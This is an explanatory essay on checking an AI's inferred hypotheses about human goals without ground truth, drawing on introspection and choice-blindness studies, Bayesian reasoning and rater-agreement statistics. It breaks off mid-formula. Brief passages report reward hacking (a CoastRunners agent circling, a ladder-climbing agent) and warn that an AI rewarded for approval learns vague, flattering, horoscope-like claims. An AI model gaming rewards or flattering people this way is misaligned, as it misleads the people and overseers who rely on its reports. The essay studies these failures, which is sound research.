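# Checking an AI's hypotheses about human goals without ground truth or reliable human feedback

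## What is a hypothesis about human goals, and what would make it correct?

Value learning is the attempt to build an AI that uses data to infer what people want, without anyone having to tell it in full. The data can be choices, conversations, writing, or records of people's daily activities. The system uses this data to form a goal hypothesis, which is an explicit claim about what a person, or people in general, ultimately want. Someone then has to check this claim. Engineers normally score a system against ground truth, meaning a correct answer they know independently of the system, but nobody has such an answer for human goals. The people the hypothesis describes are the obvious ones to ask, but they are unreliable judges of it.

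Researchers turned to learning people's goals because specifying them by hand goes wrong so easily. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) introduces the subject with the story of King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and lost his food and his daughter. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an AI that learned to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It scored highly by going in circles and never finished the race.

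The wiki article *Value learning* traces the idea to Daniel Dewey, who proposed in 2011 that an AI should consider many possible sets of values and weight each by its likelihood. Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, gives an example. The AI might be 3% confident that utility function U₁ is the right one, 17% confident in U₂, and so on through a long list of candidates. It acts on the weighted average, 0.03U₁ + 0.17U₂ + …, and adjusts the weights as evidence comes in. The difficulty is in saying what makes a utility function "right". Petersen borrows an illustration from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone has written down the values the AI should serve and put them in an envelope. The AI can guess at the contents and improve its guesses, and anyone can score them by opening the envelope, but there is no such envelope for a real person.

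### Ends and means

A terminal goal is something a person wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something she wants because it leads to something else she wants. In Petersen's example, someone wants money for a holiday, the holiday in order to relax, and the relaxation in order to feel good. The chain ends there, because she has little to say when asked why she wants to feel good. His other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Within a few hours it was protecting its queen, but it would give the queen up whenever the sacrifice won the game.

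Terminal and instrumental values are harder to tell apart in people. The Alignment Forum's wiki entry *Terminal Value* says nobody knows whether humans have terminal values that are clearly distinct from their instrumental ones.

Mistaking a means for an end can do great damage. Van Roy shows this with a toy world of three states. The common state gives a reward of 0, the instrumental state gives −1, and the terminal state gives a large reward M. An agent can reach the terminal state only through the instrumental one, and afterwards it spends a long time in the common state before it gets another chance. The best policy is to keep moving. Suppose the written reward function is slightly wrong and credits the instrumental state with M/20, because good things tend to follow from it. An agent that maximises average reward will then stay in the instrumental state forever, since M/20 at every step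 gives a higher average than an occasional M. Under the true reward function it earns −1 at every step, which is the worst possible average. Van Roy states a general theorem that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, produces this result if M is large enough and chances to reach the terminal state are rare enough.

The toy world is built to make the point, but Van Roy recounts a 2017 experiment with a similar result. People compared short clips of play in the game Montezuma's Revenge, and a system learned a reward function from their choices. Getting a key requires climbing a ladder, so people preferred clips in which the character climbed. The resulting agent climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there.

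### What a hypothesis looks like, and how much it covers

A goal hypothesis can be a reward function, which gives each situation or outcome a number for how good it is. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods that infer goals from observed behaviour, produces hypotheses of this kind. A hypothesis can also be a list of goals with a weight on each. *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems* (Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a list of relevant values from a value system, which also includes the person's priorities among them. A third form is a description in ordinary words, which a language model would most naturally produce.

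Each form of hypothesis leaves something out. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) object that utility functions and preference orderings offer no practical way to represent reasons. They can record that someone ranks health highly, but not that she wants it in order to be present for her children. The objection applies better to preference orderings than to reward functions, which can assign value only to ends and leave the means to planning. Text can express reasons, but Edelman and colleagues find it too loose, because the words alone don't determine how to apply it.

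Hypotheses also differ in how much they cover. *What is ambitious value learning?* defines ambitious value learning as learning an explicit utility function from human behaviour that an AI can then maximise. The function is meant to capture what people care about so well that the AI could make the world better for them than they could themselves. This is considerably harder than imitating people, because the AI has to work out which of their actions were mistakes instead of copying them all.

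Narrow value learning has a more modest aim. *What is narrow value learning?* defines it as producing the behaviour people want in some limited domain, without expecting that behaviour to generalise to novel circumstances. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* instead distinguishes the two by the kind of goal learned. In its example, the narrow learner learns that someone is trying to schedule an appointment for Tuesday and would rather not inconvenience anyone, whereas the ambitious learner learns that person's preferences over long-term outcomes well enough to keep pursuing them if the person died tomorrow. On either definition, goals fall on a spectrum from narrow to ambitious, with taste in food near the narrow end and life goals near the ambitious end.

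The more ambitious a hypothesis is, the harder it is to check. If an AI books the wrong appointment, its user soon finds out. A wrong claim about what she wants out of life might never come to light, or might do so only after the AI has acted on it for years. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* makes a reasonable case that narrow learning could achieve more than it first appears, because people have many clear instrumental goals, such as staying in control of the AI systems they deploy. That is a reason to rely less on ambitious hypotheses, but it doesn't make them easier to verify.

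### Mara's list

Mara is a hospital doctor. An AI has studied her and reports that she ultimately wants to relieve suffering, to be respected by colleagues, to be close to her family, and to avoid boredom. Mara rejects the second goal, saying she doesn't care what her colleagues think of her.

The AI may be wrong about Mara. Liscio and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a software agent estimates the values of a woman called Amber, and they distinguish faults that need different repairs. The agent may have chosen from a set of values that lacked the one she holds, or it may have had the right set and misread her behaviour. Either could have happened with Mara. What the AI labelled "respect" might be a wish to work on hard cases, which it had no term for. Or it might have seen her cultivate senior colleagues and missed that she does it to get her patients scanned sooner. Respect would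 then be a means to the first item on the list, and an AI that treated it as an end would make the ladder mistake, helping her win admirers to the detriment of her patients.

Mara may also be wrong about herself, since people have limited access to their own motives, or there may be no fact for either of them to be right about. *Value learning in the absence of ground truth* takes this last view of human values in general, because small changes in context alter which values people draw on.

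### Three things "correct" could mean

Deciding whether Mara or the AI is right requires first saying what the list is supposed to be correct about. Gabriel distinguishes six things an AI could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, a person's interests, and moral values. The last two concern what is good for Mara or what is right, and an accurate account of what she wants could do badly on both. The other four suggest three standards for her list.

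On the first standard, the list is correct if it explains what she does. This is close to what Gabriel calls revealed preferences. It has the advantage that we can observe behaviour, but people do things for reasons they would disown. Gabriel mentions addiction, ignorance of the consequences, and the way people with few opportunities learn to want less. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough for aligning AI with human values.

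On the second standard, the list is correct if she now endorses the goals on it as her own. On the third, it is correct if she would endorse it after good reflection. Gabriel's version is what a person would want if she were rational and informed. *Ambitious vs narrow value learning* describes a similar standard, on which something is valuable to the extent that a person would judge it valuable after extensive deliberation. The third standard excludes goals that come from ignorance or confusion, but someone has to decide how to exclude them, and Gabriel notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical. It may also give more than one answer for the same person. In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, one participant suggests that a person who hears convincing argument A but not B could end up with different life goals from one who hears B but not A.

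The same list of goals can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Suppose Mara volunteers to present at every department meeting, and broods for days when a senior colleague criticises her. "To be respected by colleagues" explains this behaviour, but she rejects it. She readily endorses the family item, though she has worked the last four public holidays when she could have been at home. Her behaviour counts against that item but doesn't refute it, because, as Edelman and colleagues point out, putting career before relationships looks the same from outside whether it comes from ambition or from social pressure. The boredom item fits her behaviour and she accepts it, but after a month's leave and some long conversations she might decide that restlessness is a trait she has to manage rather than a goal she ever wanted to pursue.

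The standards also give Mara's "no" different weights. Under the first standard, it is one more piece of behaviour for the AI to explain, and a wish to be respected might explain it well, since such a wish is a little embarrassing to admit. Under the second, her "no" settles whether the hypothesis is correct, provided she is sincere and has understood the item. Under the third, it is evidence about what she would say later, and the strength of that evidence depends on how much she has already thought about the question.

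Some disputes of this kind are about which of the things a person cares about count as their values, not about any hidden fact. Another participant in the same discussion grants that in a sense he cares about being held in high esteem and having a comfortable life, as his behaviour across different environments would show. But he won't call these his values, and identifies with his reflective goals instead. If Mara is in his position, she and the AI could agree on everything she has ever done and felt, and still disagree about the list.

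### Why a bare list is hard to score

Even with a fixed standard, the AI's report leaves out most of what a test would need, starting with the weight of each goal. Suppose the hospital asks Mara to cover Saturday, which is her son's birthday. On a scale from −5 to +5, say the shift scores +3 for suffering relieved, +1 for respect, −4 for closeness to family and 0 for boredom avoided. If the goals have weights of 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 0.4 and she should take the shift. If the weights on suffering and family are swapped, the total is −1.0 and she should stay at home. The AI's list of four goals fits both sets of weights, so whatever Mara does on Saturday can't count for or against it.

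Adding one set of weights would help, but priorities change with circumstances. Liscio and colleagues give the example of someone who generally puts freedom above safety but reverses the order during a pandemic. Mara may put her family first in an ordinary week and her patients first in an epidemic. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) similarly criticizes current methods that fine-tune language models on human preferences for treating those preferences as homogeneous and static. A weighted sum also assumes that Mara trades her goals against each other at a steady rate, but she might refuse to miss a birthday for anything short of a major emergency. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) calls for models that include how people bring their values onto a common scale, which a weighted sum takes as given.

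The scope of a goal can also be unclear. Relieving suffering could mean relieving her own patients' suffering, or everyone's, or animals' too. "Her family" might or might not include her estranged brother.

The wording of a hypothesis can allow several readings. Edelman and colleagues imagine a student who asks an AI instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. The AI could supply the answers, refuse so that the student learns, or explain only the concepts, and each counts as helpful on some reading. Mara's second item, to be respected, is also ambiguous. It might mean that colleagues admire her, defer to her, or trust her clinical judgement. If the AI meant the last and she heard the first, her rejection shows how she read the phrase but very little about her goals. The items may also be different sorts of things. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*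 (2024) separates values from preferences, which rest on a person's current understanding of her options, and from goals, which are often strategies for pursuing some value. In this sense, relieving suffering looks like a value, while avoiding boredom could be a preference that Mara would no longer have in a different job.

A complete reward function would remove most of this ambiguity, because it assigns a number to every outcome and so has definite implications for Saturday. But Mara could not tell whether a table of numbers covering every situation she might face describes her, and translating it into a few sentences would make it ambiguous again.

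The rules of chess define winning, so they provide a ground truth for the player's goal within the game. Van Roy writes the player's reward function as 1 for every winning position, −1 for every losing one, and 0 for the rest. Whether a queen is worth more than a knight is then a question about means, which anyone can answer by playing a few thousand games and counting the wins. But the rules don't determine what the people playing want. A father who lets his daughter win wants something the rules leave out, and the final position won't show what it was.

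No rulebook defines winning for Mara, so whoever builds the AI has to supply a standard. *Learning values, or defining them?* raises this objection to value learning in general, because when the target has no satisfactory definition, the learning procedure ends up defining it. For example, an AI that revises its guesses to fit Mara's behaviour at work will keep respect on its list of her goals, while one that revises them to win her agreement will drop it the first time she objects.

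## Why can't people read the list and say whether it is right?

Mara said the AI was right about suffering, family and boredom, and wrong about respect. This doesn't settle whether the list is right, because her answers are evidence about it only to the extent that she would have answered a different list differently. Psychologists have found several ways in which people's judgments about themselves fail that condition.

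### Explaining a choice without knowing its cause

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment they ran in a shop under the guise of a consumer survey. They laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality and why. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

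Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. The knit of a stocking, for example, is a more plausible reason for liking it than its place on a table. A 1931 experiment by Norman Maier fits this account. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and typically within 45 seconds they thought of turning it into a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questioning. Some participants had earlier seen him twirl a weight on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

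If people infer their motives from what seems plausible, a stranger should be able to infer them equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a counselling job. The experimenters varied five details in the file, such as whether the applicant was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. The readers rated the applicant and then estimated how much each detail had swayed them. Other people, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect their own judgment. For ratings of intelligence, the readers' estimates correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement, but the outsiders' guesses correlated 0.98. For ratings of how likeable the applicant was, the readers' estimates correlated −0.31 with the true effects, and the outsiders did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore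 propose that a correct self-report shows self-awareness only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess.

Mara would struggle to meet that standard. She may say that she volunteers to present at department meetings because teaching junior doctors helps patients, but a colleague who had never met her might guess the same of any doctor. The AI's report also covers what she wants for its own sake. If she replies that she cultivates senior colleagues only to get her patients scanned sooner, she is explaining why she wants their good opinion, and people tend to answer that kind of question with whatever reason seems plausible. Nisbett and Wilson grant that people know their own emotions, evaluations and plans better than observers do. So Mara can report that a colleague's criticism upset her more reliably than she can explain why it did.

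Critics have challenged these experiments, and Nisbett and Wilson themselves admit that they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Their own predictions, however, turned out no better than their subjects' reports. They also admit that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Other psychologists objected to the statistical tests in the applicant study, and a reanalysis found evidence that the readers had some access to their reasons. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people who cite the stocking experiment against introspection misidentify what introspection is supposed to reveal.

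The experiments also concern small influences on momentary judgments. A shopper who didn't know that the stockings' position had influenced her choice still knew that she wanted good ones. Similarly, Mara could know most of her main goals and still be wrong about which of them makes her go to the front of the room at department meetings.

### Defending answers they never gave

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, showed 120 people fifteen pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair they found more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed 46 of the 354 swaps (13%) at the time. Including those who claimed afterwards to have noticed, the figure was at most 26%. Participants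 did no better when the two faces looked very different.

Most participants then justified the choice they hadn't made. Independent raters found these reasons as confident, detailed and emotional as those given for real choices. Some participants cited features that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blonde. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

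People can fail to notice that their stated moral opinions have been reversed, and can even argue for the reversed version. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with twelve moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. When participants turned the page, a hidden slip of paper came away, which reversed the meaning of two statements but left the ratings unchanged. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email on a large scale now appeared to agree that it should be permitted. The experimenters then asked participants to read some of their answers aloud and explain them. Sixty-nine percent accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when people had given the most extreme rating, they missed 31% of the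 reversals. Those who described their moral opinions as strong were no better at catching them.

A common way to check a self-report is to ask for reasons. If Mara accepts "to avoid boredom" and then explains movingly why it matters to her, her explanation adds little evidence beyond her "yes", because she might have explained the opposite just as well.

Guided questioning can help. In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) report that people miss 79.6% of the swaps under the original procedure, a figure they cite from earlier work. They repeated the procedure, but for some choices an expert interviewer helped the person describe how she had chosen. With this help, people detected 80% of the swaps. The researchers conclude that people are usually unaware of their decision processes but can become aware of them through specific mental acts.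 However, the result shows most directly that people remembered which face they had picked, and they could remember that and still be wrong about why they picked it. Similarly, a good interviewer could help Mara recall what was on her mind before she volunteered to present, without establishing whether those thoughts came from a wish for respect.

Some participants may also notice more than they admit. In recent experiments, people's pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they reported anything, which suggests that they were reluctant to speak up. Their verdicts would still be no more useful, because they said "yes" despite suspecting that something was wrong. Answering may also change what people prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) note in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* that people sometimes come to prefer the swapped option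 within seconds, so asking about a preference can help to form it.

### A description that fits almost anyone

In a classroom experiment, the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions and promised each a personality sketch based on it (*The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, 1949). A week later, each student received a typed page with their name on it, but every page had the same thirteen statements, most of which Forer had taken from an astrology book. When asked to rate from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, 34 students gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, the students marked 10.2 of the thirteen statements as true.

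The students had some reason to accept the statements, most of which probably were true of them. "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself", which 38 of them accepted, is true of most people. Forer objected that such statements don't distinguish one person from another. People share most traits and differ in how strong each one is, so a sketch has to include those strengths to describe an individual. Mara's list has the same problem. Relieving suffering, being close to one's family and avoiding boredom would suit most of the doctors in her hospital, so without weights the list hardly distinguishes her from them.

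Forer also found that students' approval of the questionnaire didn't depend on how many statements they had accepted. The most critical student accepted only five and rated the sketch 2, but still rated the questionnaire 4. Similarly, if an AI opened with a few safe platitudes, Mara might trust its stranger claims.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the value of her "yes":

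P(right | yes) = P(yes | right) × P(right) ÷ [P(yes | right) × P(right) + P(yes | wrong) × P(wrong)]

In this invented example, the list has a 50% chance of being right before Mara reads it. If the list is vague, she would accept it 95% of the time if it were right and 85% of the time if it were wrong, so her "yes" raises the probability to 0.475 ÷ (0.475 + 0.425), or about 53%. If the list is specific, she might accept it 80% of the time if right and 20% of the time if wrong. Her "yes" then raises the probability to 80%, even though she is less likely to accept a right list when it is specific than when it is vague. The size of the increase depends on the ratio between the two acceptance rates, which is about 1.1 for the vague list and 4 for the specific one. If she would accept a wrong list as readily as a right one, the ratio is 1 and her "yes" leaves the probability at 50%.

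Training can push the ratio towards 1. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, warn that an AI trained on human judgments might have no notion of truth apart from the answers people say are best. If its developers reward it for lists that people accept, it has an incentive to write statements that almost anyone would accept, as astrologers do. People then accept more of the wrong lists, so approval becomes more common but is weaker evidence that a list is right.

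### True but unflattering goals

Besides saying "yes" too easily, Mara may say "no" to something true. DW's *The psychology behind why we believe in horoscopes* notes that people tend to prefer positive statements about themselves and reject negative ones. They may do this to look good to whoever is asking (social desirability) or because they believe the flattering answer themselves (self-deception). If Mara knows that she wants her colleagues' respect but would rather not tell a system that her hospital runs, a guarantee of privacy might lead her to admit it. If she has deceived herself about it, privacy won't help, and she will seem sincere when she denies it.

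Forer's students showed some sign of this. Only 12 of the 39 accepted that some of their aspirations were "pretty unrealistic", the lowest figure for any statement. But 35 accepted that they were worried and insecure inside, and 28 accepted that they had a great need for other people to like and admire them, which is close to the item Mara rejects. No one knows how many of the students really had unrealistic aspirations, so 12 might have been the correct number.

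Clearer evidence came three weeks later, when the students knew about the trick and Forer asked 32 of them to write down from memory the ratings they had given. Of the sixteen who had rated the sketch a perfect 5, eight remembered a lower rating. No student remembered a higher rating than they had given. Forer thought they misremembered to protect their self-esteem. The result is also a good reason to write down Mara's verdict when she gives it.

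People sometimes deny what influenced them for reasons other than vanity. Nisbett and Wilson describe experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that people are less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders are present. The subjects insisted that the others had made no difference, no matter how the experimenters asked. People who had only heard the experiments described also thought that bystanders would make no difference to anyone. Both groups may have had the wrong theory about how people behave, so the subjects' denials needn't have been self-protection.

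Answers that go against a person's self-image deserve more weight, as the Bayes calculation shows. Suppose, again with invented rates, that Mara finds wanting respect embarrassing and would admit to it 30% of the time if it were true and 5% of the time if it were false. If the probability that she wants respect starts at 50%, an admission raises it to 86%, but a denial lowers it only to 42%, because she would probably deny it either way. The pattern reverses for a flattering item such as closeness to family. If she would accept it 98% of the time when it is true and 85% of the time when it is false, a "yes" raises the probability from 50% to just 54%, whereas a "no" lowers it to 12%.

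An AI could abuse this reasoning by taking every denial as proof of repression. On these numbers, Mara's "no" is still evidence against the hypothesis, though weak. It would be evidence for the hypothesis only if people who want respect deny wanting it more often than people who don't, and the AI would need data to show this.

### Goals that reach beyond anyone's experience

Even a candid person with perfect insight into her past would struggle to judge some items. Mara's wish to relieve suffering comes from years on hospital wards, where relieving suffering and caring for people who suffer are nearly the same thing. If a cheap drug abolished suffering, the first goal would be achieved, but she would have no one left to care for. She has never had to decide which of the two goals she holds, and when she accepts the item she is probably thinking of her patients.

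Irving and Askell give several reasons why direct questions about values get unreliable answers. People make quick judgments when they would do better to deliberate, they lack specialist knowledge, and some questions require more reasoning than a person can do. The correct answer may also depend on a particular community's practices. Irving and Askell suggest that people who can't report the reasoning behind their values may still be able to judge specific cases. For example, Mara can say whether to sedate a frightened patient who wants to stay awake for his brother's visit, even if she can't define "relieving suffering".

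Making a question concrete doesn't guarantee a good answer. Hall and colleagues gave half of their participants general moral principles and the other half current controversies that illustrated them. People corrected 44% of the reversed principles and 50% of the reversed controversies. The difference in what they noticed on the spot was due to politically active participants, who did better on the controversies. This suggests that concrete cases help most when people have already had to deal with them. For that reason, Mara's verdict on sedation is much more useful than her verdict on a world without suffering.

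Describing that world to her vividly may not help much, because people are poor at predicting what will move them. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out had no detectable effect on how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact, and students who hadn't read it predicted that it would have. If people can misjudge the effect of one paragraph, we should have little confidence in Mara's prediction of how she would feel about the end of all suffering.

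### Asking for a better verdict

Mara is still the best source for much of what the AI needs. She can tell it that her head of department asked her to give those presentations, or that she worked the public holidays because a colleague was ill. She can also explain that she took "respected" to mean "admired". These corrections concern the AI's evidence and wording, and other people can check many of them.

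If the standard is what Mara endorses now, her agreement settles whether the list is right, but it should at least be steady enough to last until next week. One test is to read her answers back to her later with one of them reversed and see whether she notices. Hall and colleagues considered treating an opinion as real only if its owner notices the reversal, but hesitated because that would disqualify a great many of the attitudes that surveys measure. A milder use of the test is to find which answers Mara holds firmly enough to defend against a change, provided that someone explains the trick to her afterwards.

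Mara should also write down her own goals before she sees the AI's list, so that its wording can't influence what she writes. She should then judge the items one at a time, because Forer concluded that overall verdicts mislead more than verdicts on specific statements.

Forced trade-offs reveal more, because Mara can't accept every goal. If she is asked whether she would miss her son's birthday to cover a shift, she has to rank two goals that both reflect well on her, so wanting to look good can't easily determine her answer. Her answer also gives evidence about the goals' relative weights, which the list left out. A choice between interesting work that nobody notices and dull work that everyone admires is less useful, because one answer is more flattering.

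Decoy lists address the problem of easy agreement. Skepticality's *A Collection of Strange Beliefs, Amusing Deceptions, and Dangerous Delusions* describes a test that the psychologist Barry Beyerstein suggested for personality readings. The person giving the readings writes profiles of many clients and removes the names, and each client tries to pick out her own. The AI's list for Mara could similarly be mixed with nine lists it wrote for other people. If hers fits her no better than the rest, she has a 10% chance of picking it. Suppose she would pick it 60% of the time if it captures something particular to her. A correct pick would then raise the probability that the list captures something particular to her from 50% to 86%.

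The nine decoy lists should come from doctors of Mara's age with families like hers. If they describe people in other professions, she will recognise her own list by her profession. They should also be about as flattering as hers, or she may pick the doctor she would like to be. At least one should differ from hers only on the disputed point, for example by making respect a means to better care for her patients. Even then, picking her own list would show only that it fits her better than the other nine. As the Skepticality page notes, Beyerstein's test still relies on the clients' own judgment, and it guards against self-deception but does not measure a profile's accuracy.

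Decoys can also supply one of the numbers the Bayes calculation needs. If Mara judges each list separately, without knowing which is hers, the share of decoys she accepts estimates how often she says "yes" to a wrong list. This estimate will be somewhat too high, because some decoys will happen to be true of her. The other number, how often she says "yes" to a right list, can't be estimated this way, because that would require a list of her goals already known to be right.

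## Can more raters or better scoring make up for unreliable answers?

One verdict from Mara is weak evidence about her list, so the hospital could ask her again on other days or ask the people who work with her. If the AI's hypothesis is about doctors in general, the hospital could ask a hundred doctors about themselves. The answers will differ, and whether collecting more of them would help depends on why they differ.

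### Error, bias and real differences

Suppose researchers ask doctors to rate from 0 to 10 how much they want their colleagues' respect. A doctor who answers 6 on Monday might answer 5 on Thursday because she is tired or reads the question differently. This random error raises answers as often as it lowers them. If the wish is embarrassing to admit, most doctors will also answer too low, which is a shared bias. And some doctors want respect more than others do, which is a real difference in values rather than a mistake.

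Averaging raters' answers reduces their random error but not the bias they share. Suppose a hundred colleagues rate how much Mara wants respect. Each colleague's random error has a standard deviation of 1 point, and all of them rate her 0.5 points too low because they like her and find the wish unflattering. Averaging cuts the random error to 1 ÷ √100, or 0.1, but the average is still 0.5 points too low. The typical total error falls from √(1² + 0.5²) ≈ 1.12 points for one colleague to √(0.1² + 0.5²) ≈ 0.51 for a hundred, and ten thousand colleagues would only bring it down to 0.50. If each colleague's typical error were still 1.12 but their errors were independent, averaging five colleagues would be enough to reach 0.50, since 1.12 ÷ √5 ≈ 0.50.

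A large sample can also create false confidence. The usual 95% margin of error for the hundred colleagues is about ±0.2, so their interval would probably miss the true value, which is 0.5 away.

Douven (2026) explains in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* that averaging helps in forecasting because forecasters' errors are partly independent. He defines a crowd's diversity as weak correlation between its members' errors rather than a wide spread of estimates. Mara's colleagues could give her ratings several points apart and still nearly all rate her too low.

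Averaging answers is also a mistake when people's values really differ. If half the doctors want respect at a level of 2 and half at a level of 8, the average of 5 matches none of them. A good hypothesis about doctors would describe both groups.

Asking everyone twice helps separate random error from stable differences between people. Suppose the doctors' answers have a variance of 4, and the correlation between the first and second rounds is 0.75. Then about 3 of the 4 is stable and about 1 is random. The stable part includes both real differences in how much doctors want respect and differences in how embarrassed they are to admit it. A bias that everyone shares equally shifts all the answers by the same amount, so it adds nothing to the variance, and repeating the survey would not reveal it.

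### Agreement without accuracy

Researchers who have people label texts or episodes with the values they express usually report how far the labellers agree. A common statistic is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each review the same 100 episodes from doctors' working lives and mark 20 as showing a wish for respect. They both mark 14 of the same episodes and both leave 74 unmarked, so they agree on 88%. If each had marked 20 episodes at random, they would agree on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8, or 68%, on average. Kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is therefore (0.88 − 0.68) ÷ 0.32, or about 0.63.

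Kappa measures reliability, which is how much raters or repeated measurements agree. Validity is whether the labels capture what they are meant to capture, and it can fall while reliability rises. For example, the project's leader could raise kappa by telling the readers to mark every episode in which a doctor volunteers to present. The readers would then almost always agree, but their labels would record who volunteers, including Mara on the days when her head of department asked her to.

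Low reliability limits validity. In the standard theory of psychological tests, a measure's correlation with its target can't exceed the square root of its reliability, where reliability is the correlation between repeated measurements. A reliability of 0.64 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.8. High reliability raises this limit but doesn't guarantee validity, because a perfectly repeatable measure can still be uncorrelated with its target. When readers label episodes with values, they may disagree through no fault of their own, because an episode can fit more than one value. For example, Mara correcting a colleague in public might show a wish for respect, concern for a patient, or both.

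Language models are cheap raters, so a hospital might ask fifteen of them to check the first AI's list, but they may make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority answer was sometimes wrong even then. The researchers could detect these errors because the questions had an answer key; without one, they would have seen only that most of the models agreed.

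Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measures the errors that language models share when they judge which of two answers people would prefer. Errors are about as correlated between judges from different providers as between judges from the same provider, and more accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. The paper proposes discounting agreement between judges whose errors are correlated, but finding out which errors they share requires some questions with trusted answers.

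Consensus is still useful when models' wrong answers differ, because then many models will agree only on the right one. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) finds that agreement between models can even outperform systems trained to grade each step of an argument. But it also defines a "shared-error floor", the probability that every model gives the same wrong answer, and no measure of agreement can detect those cases. People who share a culture's ideas about what a good doctor wants could also all make the same mistake, but these studies only cover models, so they don't tell us how often that would happen.

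### Estimating accuracy from agreement

When several clinicians question the same patient, they may record different answers, and nobody knows the true one. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the true answers and each clinician's error rates together.

It starts from a guess at the truth, such as the majority answer for each patient. Treating these guesses as correct gives an estimate of how often each clinician makes each kind of mistake. Those error rates then give a better estimate of the truth:

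P(truth is k | answers) ∝ P(k) × P(rater 1's answer | k) × P(rater 2's answer | k) × …

P(k) is how common answer k is overall. The new probabilities replace the original guesses, and the two steps repeat until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl judge whether each episode in a long series shows a wish for respect. Ana is right 90% of the time and the other two 60% of the time. For simplicity, half the episodes show the wish, and each rater is equally likely to err in either direction. On one episode, Ana says "yes" and the others say "no". The weight for "yes" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and the weight for "no" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 80%, although a majority vote would give "no".

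We can work out Ana's accuracy from how often the raters agree, without an answer key. Ana agrees with Ben on 58% of the episodes and with Carl on 58%, but Ben and Carl agree on only 52%. A rater's edge is twice her accuracy minus 1, so random guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. If the raters' mistakes are independent, then twice the agreement between two of them, minus 1, equals the product of their edges. This product is 0.16 for Ana and Ben, 0.16 for Ana and Carl, and 0.04 for Ben and Carl. Ana's edge must therefore be √(0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 0.04) = 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%.

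This calculation fails when raters' errors are correlated. Suppose Ben and Carl had the same supervisor and always give the same label, though each is still right only 60% of the time. They now agree with each other on 100% of the episodes and still agree with Ana on 58%. The same formula gives Ana, the best rater, an edge of √(0.16 × 0.16 ÷ 1) = 0.16, or an accuracy of 58%, and estimates Ben and Carl's accuracy at 100%.

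A statistician who knows about the supervisor can allow for it by treating Ben and Carl as one rater. But if all three raters mislabel a wish for respect as helpfulness in the same episodes, the mistake cannot be detected from their labels. The method treats as true whichever hidden labels best explain who agrees with whom, and a shared mistake explains agreement as well as a correct label does. The method must also assume that most raters do better than chance, because the agreement figures would be the same if all of them were systematically wrong. It also counts legitimate disagreement as error, for example when Ana understands respect as being trusted and the others understand it as being admired.

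### Rewarding honest answers

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, is a scoring method for people who know the answer but might not give it. Each person answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. Answers that are more common than people predicted score higher.

Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, write the score of a person who gives answer k as

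score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α × Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

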